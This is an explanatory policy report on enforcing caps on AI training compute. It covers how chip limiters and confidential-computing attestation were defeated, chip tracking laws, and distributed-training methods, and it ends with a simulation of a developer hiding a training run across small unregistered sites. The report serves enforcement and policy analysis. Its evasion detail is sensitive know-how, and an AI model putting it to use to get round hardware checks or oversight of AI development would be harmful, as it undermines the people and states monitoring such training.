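NVIDIA has already tried to stop buyers from using its chips for one kind of computing. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners, who earn currency by solving computational puzzles, were buying so many gaming cards that players could not find them. That February, the company announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect mining of the currency Ethereum and run it at about half speed. It said a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card) would keep people from removing the limit.

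The following month NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. NVIDIA put improved limiters on other gaming cards from May 2021. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed later that year, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. The limiters became largely irrelevant in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

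The limiter is an imperfect guide to a training cap. It had to distinguish mining from games and other work, and Petrie argues that offline licensing should be simpler because it stops all work equally. But a cap that left inference unrestricted would again have to distinguish between types of work. NVIDIA was also protecting its supply to gamers, so it may have invested less in the limiter than a government would to protect international security. However, miners and software developers, not states, defeated the limiter within about 15 months, and they did not have to alter the chips.

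### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Many proposals for built-in limits would build on confidential computing, a security feature that cloud companies already use. It encrypts a customer's data while a processor works on it, to keep the machine's owner from reading it. The processor also produces a signed report, called an attestation, that describes the hardware and software in use. An authority could use these reports to confirm that a chip was running the required firmware.

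In September and October 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on these protections. Two of them worked on servers with an older type of memory. Battering RAM, from a group led by KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated the protections on Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered a key that an Intel processor used to sign its reports.

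TEE.fail, also led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the results to servers with newer memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The team showed that stolen keys could make an NVIDIA AI chip appear to be running with its protections on when they were off. All three attacks required physical access to the server. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to resist such attacks.

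That may be a reasonable answer for a cloud customer, because the provider can lock the building. Under a training cap, however, the building's owner is the party most likely to cheat. CNAS had warned in 2024 that commercial versions of the technology were not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The attacks weaken the case for using today's attestation reports as proof of compliance, but they do not show that FlexHEG would fail, since it would seal the memory inside the enclosure.

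### Making tampering costly and visible

Supporters of built-in limits reply that a limit does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that it only has to make cheating cost more than complying, or leave evidence that inspectors can find, and divides potential violators into three tiers:

- Commercial firms want to avoid fees or reporting. They would mostly look for weak firmware or errors in the licence check, and existing security methods can deal with most such attempts.
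- Well-funded groups outside government could also interfere physically with some chips, but not on an industrial scale.
- States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive even for them, so the greater danger is that a state would insert a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which every chip in the production run would then carry.

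Ansari wants chips to be too expensive for the first two tiers to defeat. For states, the standard would resemble that of nuclear inspections, where a government may be able to cheat but cannot be confident of hiding it.

The difficulty of tampering with each chip protects a high cap better than a low one. A violator who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP within four months would have to tamper with about 100,000 H100s. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take about 100, which a capable laboratory might alter one by one. The difficulty per chip also matters less if the attack can be copied. A firmware flaw can affect every chip of the same model, as cryptocurrency miners showed when they bypassed NVIDIA's mining limits, and a stolen signing key can be copied like any other file.

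CNAS recommends tamper-evident chips as an early step in places where inspectors can visit occasionally. But under a low cap, a training run on altered chips could finish before the next visit.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's tracking software

Location checks have made the most political progress, because the United States wants to stop chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

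In early December 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs agreed to put the act in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

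The act would help trace exported chips, but it contains no cap on training compute. As described in these reports, it would not require chips to count operations or to stop working in places where they aren't allowed. It would direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

NVIDIA and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible, but in December 2025 NVIDIA released its own tracking software, later called Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates a chip's location from data the chip produces and from network delays (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Data-centre operators could choose whether to install it, and NVIDIA said it contained no kill switch (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025).

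NVIDIA then made the software compulsory for some customers. In November 2026 it reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official partners. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

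By then the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, probably around 1% of the world's AI computing power. NVIDIA also promised physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had not announced any penalties for customers who refused to comply.

### Kill switches and sovereignty

The Chinese government objected to such features before any law required them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was ready. It asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no evidence of a backdoor.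 In August, the press reported that the authorities were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20.

NVIDIA denied the allegation and also rejected the American proposals. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued mainly that a hidden way into a chip could also let in hackers. The company had a commercial reason to object too, because foreign customers might not buy chips that the US government could turn off.

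CNAS answers that built-in limits need no secret access. An offline licence works without anyone sending a command to the chip, and Petrie and colleagues would keep FlexHEG's self-destruct function separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. These designs avoid the weakness NVIDIA describes, but they would create new targets. An attacker who disrupted the licensing system could leave lawful owners with chips that stopped working when their allowances ran out.

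The difference between a kill switch and an expiring licence may matter little to a country that imports chips, because a foreign government could disable its data centres either by sending a command or by refusing a renewal. Ansari expects importing states to resist giving that power to a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, and considers the objection political rather than technical, so better engineering would not remove it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often take as their model, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot switch them off.

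Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require signatures from several major states or a large majority of members, and that some workloads could be approved irrevocably. Governments could also use FlexHEG only to verify claims. Importing states would find that version easier to accept, but it would report a prohibited run without stopping it.

Shared control would still bind countries that must import their AI chips more than countries that can make them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to produce its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by making them without guarantee processors.

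## How one training run can be spread over separate sites

The MIRI draft's definition of a cluster, fixed sets of chips and Lucid Computing's limits on data flow all rest on the assumption that chips need fast links to train a large model together. Since 2023 researchers have weakened that assumption by finding ways for groups of chips to train mostly on their own and exchange a compressed record of their progress over an ordinary internet connection.

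### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Large training runs usually use data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At every step, each group processes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error on that batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until it receives the average, which contains one number for each of the model's parameters.

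Data centres have very fast networks for this purpose. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Internet connections usually carry hundreds of megabits per second, which is roughly tens of megabytes.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), written for MIRI, models training over such connections. In one modelled run, sites connected at 100 megabits per second (Mbps), about twice the average upload speed of an American home, train a model with 160 billion parameters. In 16-bit numbers, the gradient takes up 320 gigabytes, so sending it once takes about seven hours. Each site has 16 GH200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, these 16 chips could process 400,000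 tokens in about 24 seconds. If the sites exchanged full gradients after every such step, the chips would be idle more than 99.9% of the time.

Compressing the gradient by a factor of 150 reduces the transfer to about three minutes. The sites also do not have to exchange updates at every step. If they do so once every 19 steps, as in Rahman's model, they train for about seven and a half minutes per exchange. The transfer can then run in the background, and the chips hardly have to wait. The connection between the sites is 250 times slower than the 25-gigabit speed in the MIRI definition of a cluster.

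### The DiLoCo algorithm

The method behind most of these savings is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. One round with M sites works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. For site m, the change is Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
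4. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update θ. Every site begins the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and two sites finish their local training with values of 0.46 and 0.42. The decreases of 0.04 and 0.08 average 0.06, so the simplest update sets the shared value to 0.44. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, which pushes the update further in the direction of earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, reports that momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

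Exchanging updates every H steps instead of every step cuts the total data exchanged by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used up to 500 local steps with little loss of quality.

Splitting a run across sites lowers the model's quality mainly because the sites' copies drift apart before they are averaged. Two copies may each have good parameters, but their average can be worse than either. The drop in quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extrapolating far beyond the experiments, Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. The drop seems to be smaller for larger models, because their copies stay closer together.

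### Spreading out the exchange and tolerating failures

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent between sites but not the peak bandwidth, because every site sends all its parameter changes at the same moment. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model's parameters into fragments and sends each fragment at a different step. The sites keep training while a fragment is on its way and merge the result a few steps later. The result is slightly out of date by then, but a short delay does little harm. Sending fragments this way, as 4-bit numbers, reduces the required bandwidth about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

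Every site still has to keep pace with the others, so one slow or broken site can hold up the run. Failures are common in large runs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s.

Decoupled DiLoCo lets each site train at its own speed and report to a central synchroniser. For each fragment of the model, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of sites have reported, then waits briefly for the others if there is time. It merges the results, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends the merged fragment to all the sites. A site that fails can rejoin later by collecting the current fragments.

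The Google team tested the design partly by simulating failures. With 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, a chip would fail every 13 seconds. A single group of chips that could reorganise itself around failures did useful work only 40% of the time, while 16 independent groups did so 86% of the time. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips and produced models about as good as those from ordinary training.

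This tolerance for failure would also make a prohibited run harder to interrupt. An authority that closed one site would slow the run only slightly. Shutting down the synchroniser would stop the sites from sharing progress until the operator replaced it.

### Compression with error feedback

A site can also send only the most important part of its change. SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, divides the change into chunks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each. It sends each number it keeps as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit label for its position. A chunk therefore takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 as ordinary 32-bit numbers. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this 146-fold compression to train a model with 72.7 billion parameters.

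Discarding 98% of the numbers would normally damage the training. Error feedback prevents most of the damage by having each site store whatever it did not send and add it, slightly reduced, to the next round's change. A correction too small to send in one round grows if later changes are in the same direction, until it is large enough to be among the 64 sent. Rahman puts the remaining efficiency loss at about 1%.

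The method needs extra memory for the stored corrections. Sites also choose different numbers to send, so each site has to download every other site's update, and the amount it downloads grows with the number of sites.

Rahman's 160-billion-parameter example takes its 150-fold compression ratio from this run. But Lidin and colleagues calculated that ratio relative to 32-bit numbers, and the example's 320-gigabyte gradient is already in 16 bits. The same technique would shrink it only about 73-fold, so sending it would take nearly six minutes instead of three. That still fits within the seven and a half minutes of training between exchanges.

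### Splitting the model itself

With DiLoCo, each site must have enough memory for a complete copy of the model and everything needed to train it. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by dividing the model's layers among sites. One site holds the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to the site with the next few, and so on until the last site produces a prediction. Corrections then travel through the sites in reverse order.

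The sites have to exchange data for every small batch, not once every H steps. For the 8.6-billion-parameter model in the *Agora* report, this came to hundreds of megabits per batch before compression. Pluralis Research, the company that developed the model, restricted the intermediate results to a limited set of patterns that a site can describe with about a hundredth of the data. Communication also takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of the results passed between sites but roughly quadruples the calculation at each site.

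A pipeline stops if one of its sites goes offline. Pluralis therefore assigned several machines to each of the model's seven stages, and a program routed each batch through machines that were working. Compression errors also build up from stage to stage. Under Rahman's conservative assumptions, an eight-stage pipeline would be 56% as efficient as one without those errors.

### One operator or many owners

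Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend separate names for two situations that writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation controls the hardware at every site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, each using several data centres. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute hardware to one run.

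Distributed and decentralised training can use the same algorithms, but they pose different enforcement problems. Distributed training has a single operator whom a court can hold responsible for the whole run. In decentralised training, each hardware owner might have too little hardware to be required to register, and might know little about the other participants. But a project that invites strangers to join is hard to keep secret, since an inspector could join too.

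Kryś and colleagues define fully decentralised training as training with no central coordinator, and in 2025 they found that no project had achieved it. Later projects also kept some central functions. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to decide which participants' updates to use, and Pluralis used a single gatekeeper to admit machines to the run. An authority could try to shut down these services even if it could not find every participant.

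### Runs completed so far

The American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on as many as 112 H100s, in groups of eight spread across different continents. Each group trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates with the others. The run showed that DiLoCo worked outside the laboratory, but the model scored only 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Llama 2 7B, a slightly smaller model that Meta had trained on twice as much text in an ordinary data centre, scored 41.7%.

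| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants over the internet | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 contributing groups, usually of eight B200s | 67.1% on MMLU |
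| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips | Close to a centralised reference run |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence so far that the method can produce a useful model. At least 70 participants helped train it in return for rewards from Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. In each round, a validator tested whether participants' updates reduced the model's error and combined up to 20 of the best. The model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B (65.6%), which Meta had trained with almost twice as much compute.

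The comparison somewhat favors Covenant-72B, because Lidin and colleagues finished its training on selected data that included mathematics and instructions, and because Llama 2 dates from 2023. Even so, Covenant-72B scored below Llama 2 70B on five of the seven tests in their main comparison. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

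The run used about half the compute the MIRI draft would allow. At 40% utilisation, 20 groups of eight B200s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three months. However, eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so the draft would have required every group of that size to be registered.

The participants may not have used ordinary internet connections either. Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, with uploads limited to 110 Mbps and downloads to 500 Mbps. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a compressed update for a model of this size is about two gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbps would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps would take about ten. The real connections were probably faster, as one would expect at sites that can house B200s.

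Several organisations have announced larger models. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, over connections of one gigabit per second. But a comparison on 0G's website describes its DiLoCoX system as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a working, downloadable model. In March 2026 the company began retraining the model publicly and promised to release the weights and test results. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* announces that distributed pre-training has reached 100 billion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a model ten times larger.

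Parameter counts alone are not enough to compare these efforts with Covenant-72B, because training even a very large model briefly can take little compute. In May 2026, Rahman still listed Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo.

### The distance from frontier training

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, then among the largest models. Covenant-72B, finished a few months later, also used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. A run like it would need only about twice as much compute to exceed the MIRI limit, but about 2,000 times as much to exceed Aguirre's.

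The compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely this decade. It expects that engineers can overcome the limits on bandwidth, but that persuading enough people to contribute chips will be harder.

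Earlier projects give some idea of how much computing power volunteers might contribute. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2020. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the MIRI limit. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training makes different demands on hardware, so the same machines would probably achieve less. A comparison with Bitcoin, which pays its participants, gives a higher figure. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware of the same value could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

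### Linking large data centres

A wealthy company can avoid most of these compromises by connecting its sites with its own fibre-optic cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, and a 4,800-kilometre network would connect them.

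The design uses ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients after every step. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would process each batch in a little under five seconds. To keep the exchange below a quarter of a second, each link would have to carry six petabits per second, 60 million times the speed of the 100 Mbps connection in Rahman's example. Signals would take only 24 milliseconds to cross the network. The cables and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In about 100 days, the sites could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 50 times Aguirre's limit.

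Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus if they can get enough power for one, because it is simpler to run.

Linked data centres would be almost as easy to find as a single one. The smallest site in the design would draw 300 megawatts, 30 times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. But an authority that measured each site separately would underestimate the compute used in the run. It would have to add up the compute used at all the sites, possibly in several countries, to learn whether the developer had exceeded a cap.

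### What a gaming card can do

Supporters of decentralised training often say that people could do it on ordinary hardware. By NVIDIA's published specifications, an RTX 4090 gaming card performs up to 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the mode normally used for training, one sixth of an H100's speed. Its score under the American export rules is about a third of the H100's, because the score counts a faster, less precise mode.

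Memory is a tighter limit, because standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the gradient and the running averages that guide each adjustment. Running a finished model needs only two bytes per parameter, or less if the owner compresses it.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training speed | 165 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB |
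| Largest model it can train alone | About 1.5 billion parameters | About 5 billion parameters |
| Largest model it can run in 16-bit numbers | About 12 billion parameters | About 40 billion parameters |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 480 years | 80 years |

The model sizes in the table are upper limits, since the chip also needs memory for intermediate results. About 6,000 RTX 4090s would have the combined speed of 1,000 H100s, but running DiLoCo alone on them would be wasteful. Every card would have to hold the whole model, which could have no more than about 1.5 billion parameters. To use 10^24 FLOP, a model that small would have to process more than 100 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, and it would learn very little from most of them. Training a strong model on gaming cards would therefore require splitting it between machines.

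Volunteers have trained models on consumer hardware for several years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project that took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Pluralis-8B is the largest well-documented example. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during its 40-day run, yet the system achieved 63% of the efficiency of a group of H100s.

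Even so, the whole network did only about as much useful work as 20 H100s. At that rate, it would have needed about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. There are enough consumer cards to make up for their low speed, but an organiser would have to recruit or buy thousands of them.

A more radical approach would let each machine train its part of the model without waiting for the others. In ordinary training, the first layers can't learn from a batch until the last layers have finished with it. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give every block of layers its own version of the task. They take the correct answer, add random noise to it, and train the block to recover the answer from the noisy version and the preceding text. Some blocks learn to remove heavy noise and others light noise. To use the finished model, the operator starts with pure noise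 and passes it through the blocks in order.

A machine training one block needed only a few gigabytes of memory, which would fit on most gaming cards. The model's prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a similar model trained in the usual way. But the model was small and predicted text one byte at a time, and the researchers name A100s and GH200s as their hardware, not gaming cards. In their simulations of slow networks, the model learned almost as well as usual when 86% of the updates arrived on time, and much worse when fewer than about 60% did. The results come from the company developing the system and are little evidence of how it would work for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

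### Generating data for reinforcement learning

Kryś and colleagues think post-training suits scattered hardware better than pre-training does. In reinforcement learning, each machine can generate attempts at a task on its own and send back only text, while the organiser updates the model on a central group of chips.

Prime Intellect tested this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, for which more than 800 contributed machines or groups of machines generated attempts. Training started from QwQ-32B, a published model with 32 billion parameters. Its weights take up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so a new copy would take about 85 minutes to download at 100 Mbps. The machines could keep generating attempts during the download, because this kind of training can use attempts from a version of the model several steps old. Generating the attempts used about four times as much compute as updating the model.

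A single RTX 4090 could hold a model of this size only if its owner compressed the weights to about four bits each, which can make the attempts worse. Three or more cards together could hold the 16-bit version.

INTELLECT-2 showed that a training run could be organised across scattered hardware, but it was less clear whether the training improved the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model Prime Intellect had started with, though the training method, rather than the scattered hardware, may have been the cause. The company trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

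## How large a hidden distributed run could be and how it might be caught

Covenant-72B's organisers recruited participants openly. A developer who owned all the hardware could use similar methods in secret and keep each site too small to need registration. In May 2026 Rahman published a simulation of how much training such a developer could do and assessed the countermeasures. Rahman works for MIRI, and the simulation mainly tests MIRI's own proposal.

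### The simulated developer

The developer in the simulation is well funded and wants to train a large language model without the authorities knowing. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster the MIRI draft exempts from registration. The sites exchange updates at 100 Mbps, with a delay of a tenth of a second. The authorities search for the sites using satellite images, power and water records, internet monitoring and inspections. Rahman simulates only pre-training, because it is the hardest phase to spread across sites.

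The run can last up to 740 days. Beyond some point a longer run is not worth starting, because a rival who began later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for this limit that Epoch AI published in 2022:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates (1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year), T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that restricted research as well as training, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. The logarithms then add up to 0.493, so T is 2.03 years. A treaty that slowed the whole field would give a violator more time, because hidden hardware would take longer to become outdated.

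### Counting useful compute

A model trained across many sites is usually worse than one trained with the same number of operations in a single data centre. Rahman corrects for this in two steps:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips perform on training, calculated with the formula 6ND. The factor η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 for the efficiency lost by spreading the work out. C_local is therefore the compute that a single cluster would need for the same result. The efficiency factor is itself a product:

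η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- **η_H** covers the loss from letting each site train alone for H steps between exchanges. Rahman models it as 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α is smaller for larger models. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps give a factor of about 0.91.
- **η_comp** covers the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
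- **η_rep** covers the loss from averaging copies that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the simulated runs.
- **η_act** applies only if a pipeline of sites shares one copy of the model. It covers the loss from compressing the intermediate results that pass between them.

The second correction, χ (chi), accounts for the balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Researchers call the best balance for a given amount of compute Chinchilla-optimal, after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it in 2022. Rahman's results imply an optimum of about 25 tokens per parameter. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer must train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. C_quality is the compute a single cluster would need to train an equally good model at the best balance.

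Rahman considers this correction too harsh when the imbalance is mild. Companies often choose a smaller model and train it for longer because it is cheaper to run.

A legal cap would probably count all operations performed, however inefficiently, as the MIRI draft does. A hidden run could therefore exceed the cap before C_local reached the limit. C_quality is a better guide to what the developer would gain by breaking the law.

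### Two sites, 34 sites and 4,706 sites

Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers have a peak speed of 3.16 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days, just short of the MIRI limit. Two such sites would perform 1.6 × 10^24. With an η of 0.80, that is equivalent to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a single cluster, so two sites would pass the limit even after the first correction.

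Rahman looked for the cheapest arrangement that would reach each target in C_local:

| Target | Sites | Chips | Parameters | η | χ | C_quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | 91 billion | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200s | 160 billion | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 180 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

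The costs include servers and networking equipment but not electricity, buildings or staff.

In the 10^25 case, 34 sites with 16 GH200s each would perform about 2.75 × 10^25 operations, but only 37% of this counts towards C_local. Most of the loss comes from averaging 34 copies of the model, which alone reduces the useful compute to about 40%. Compression and the 19 steps between exchanges add little to the loss.

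Each site can hold a model of only about 160 billion parameters, and the run would train it on about 29 trillion tokens, seven times the optimal amount for a model that size. This overtraining lowers the quality-adjusted compute to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the operations performed. That is about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

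A larger network would bring steeply diminishing returns. In the 10^26 case, the sites work in pairs to hold a slightly larger model, but they still train it on 51 times the optimal amount of text. Hardware costs more than 120 times as much as in the 10^25 case, while C_quality only about triples, to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's training compute.

The $3.8 billion figure is also the least certain of the three. At 40% utilisation, 75,296 H100s could perform about 15 times as many operations in 740 days as this case implies. The chips presumably spend the rest of the time waiting for data from the other site in their pair. If engineers could reduce the waiting, they could reach the same total with far less hardware.

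All three results are modest by the standard of recent frontier models. Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times the quality-adjusted compute of the largest hidden run in the table. These figures do not support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". In the simulation, a run meant to match GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP uses 2,880 sites and $2.3 billion of hardware, but its quality-adjusted compute is only 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The figures do show that a cap as low as MIRI's would be cheap to break. The 34-site run would reach six times the limit in quality-adjusted compute.

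Every site in the simulation uses data-centre chips rather than household computers, and each site in the table costs $800,000 to $900,000. Only the internet connection resembles a home's. At average American speeds of 310 Mbps down and 57 Mbps up, the 10^25 run would still need 34 sites, and at average Chinese speeds it would need 38.

### How reliable the simulation is

Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The two-site case needs only two copies, so it goes beyond the experiments only in model size. Covenant-72B also supports that case. The 34-site case would need about twice as many parameters as Covenant-72B and more than 50 times as many operations. The 10^26 case needs 2,353 copies, almost 150 times the most used in the experiments.

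Epoch AI's rougher estimate of the loss provides a check on the middle case. Extended to 34 sites, it amounts to dividing the compute by about two. Rahman's figure for η divides it by 2.7, so the simulation estimates a larger loss from hidden training than Epoch AI's rule does. But both draw on the same scaling experiments and could share an error.

The χ correction is another extrapolation. The research behind it used models of up to 280 billion parameters but no more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman says the error beyond that could go in either direction. Estimates for pipelines are especially uncertain. With eight sites in each pipeline and cautious assumptions about compression, the C_quality of a 2,000-site network falls by 49%.

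The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of good, fresh text, which favors the developer. The 34-site run would need about twice as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, which may be possible to obtain. By the formula 6ND, the 10^26 run would need about 235 trillion tokens, or 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The developer would have to repeat text many times, and a model learns less from each repetition.

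Rahman also assumes that every site delivers its updates on time. Training methods that tolerate failures reduce the technical problem, but someone still has to repair the machines. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, 544 chips would have a failure about every four days, or roughly 190 over the whole run. The 75,296 chips in the largest case would have about 36 a day. Not every failure would require a visit, but each visit would increase the number of people who knew about the site.

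A longer run also gives the authorities more time to discover it. If, for illustration, they had a 1% chance each year of discovering any particular site, two sites would have a 96% chance of both staying hidden for 740 days. With 34 sites, the chance that all of them stayed hidden that long would be about 50%, and with 4,706 it would be practically zero. Adding sites to finish sooner would not improve the odds, because a run that took half as long would need at least twice as many sites.

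The cheapest arrangements in the table are exceptions to Rahman's claim that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. In six months, two sites would perform only about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half the MIRI limit. But five sites, with about $4 million of hardware, would reach the limit in that time, so these exceptions hardly make enforcement easier.

### Whether compute thresholds can survive

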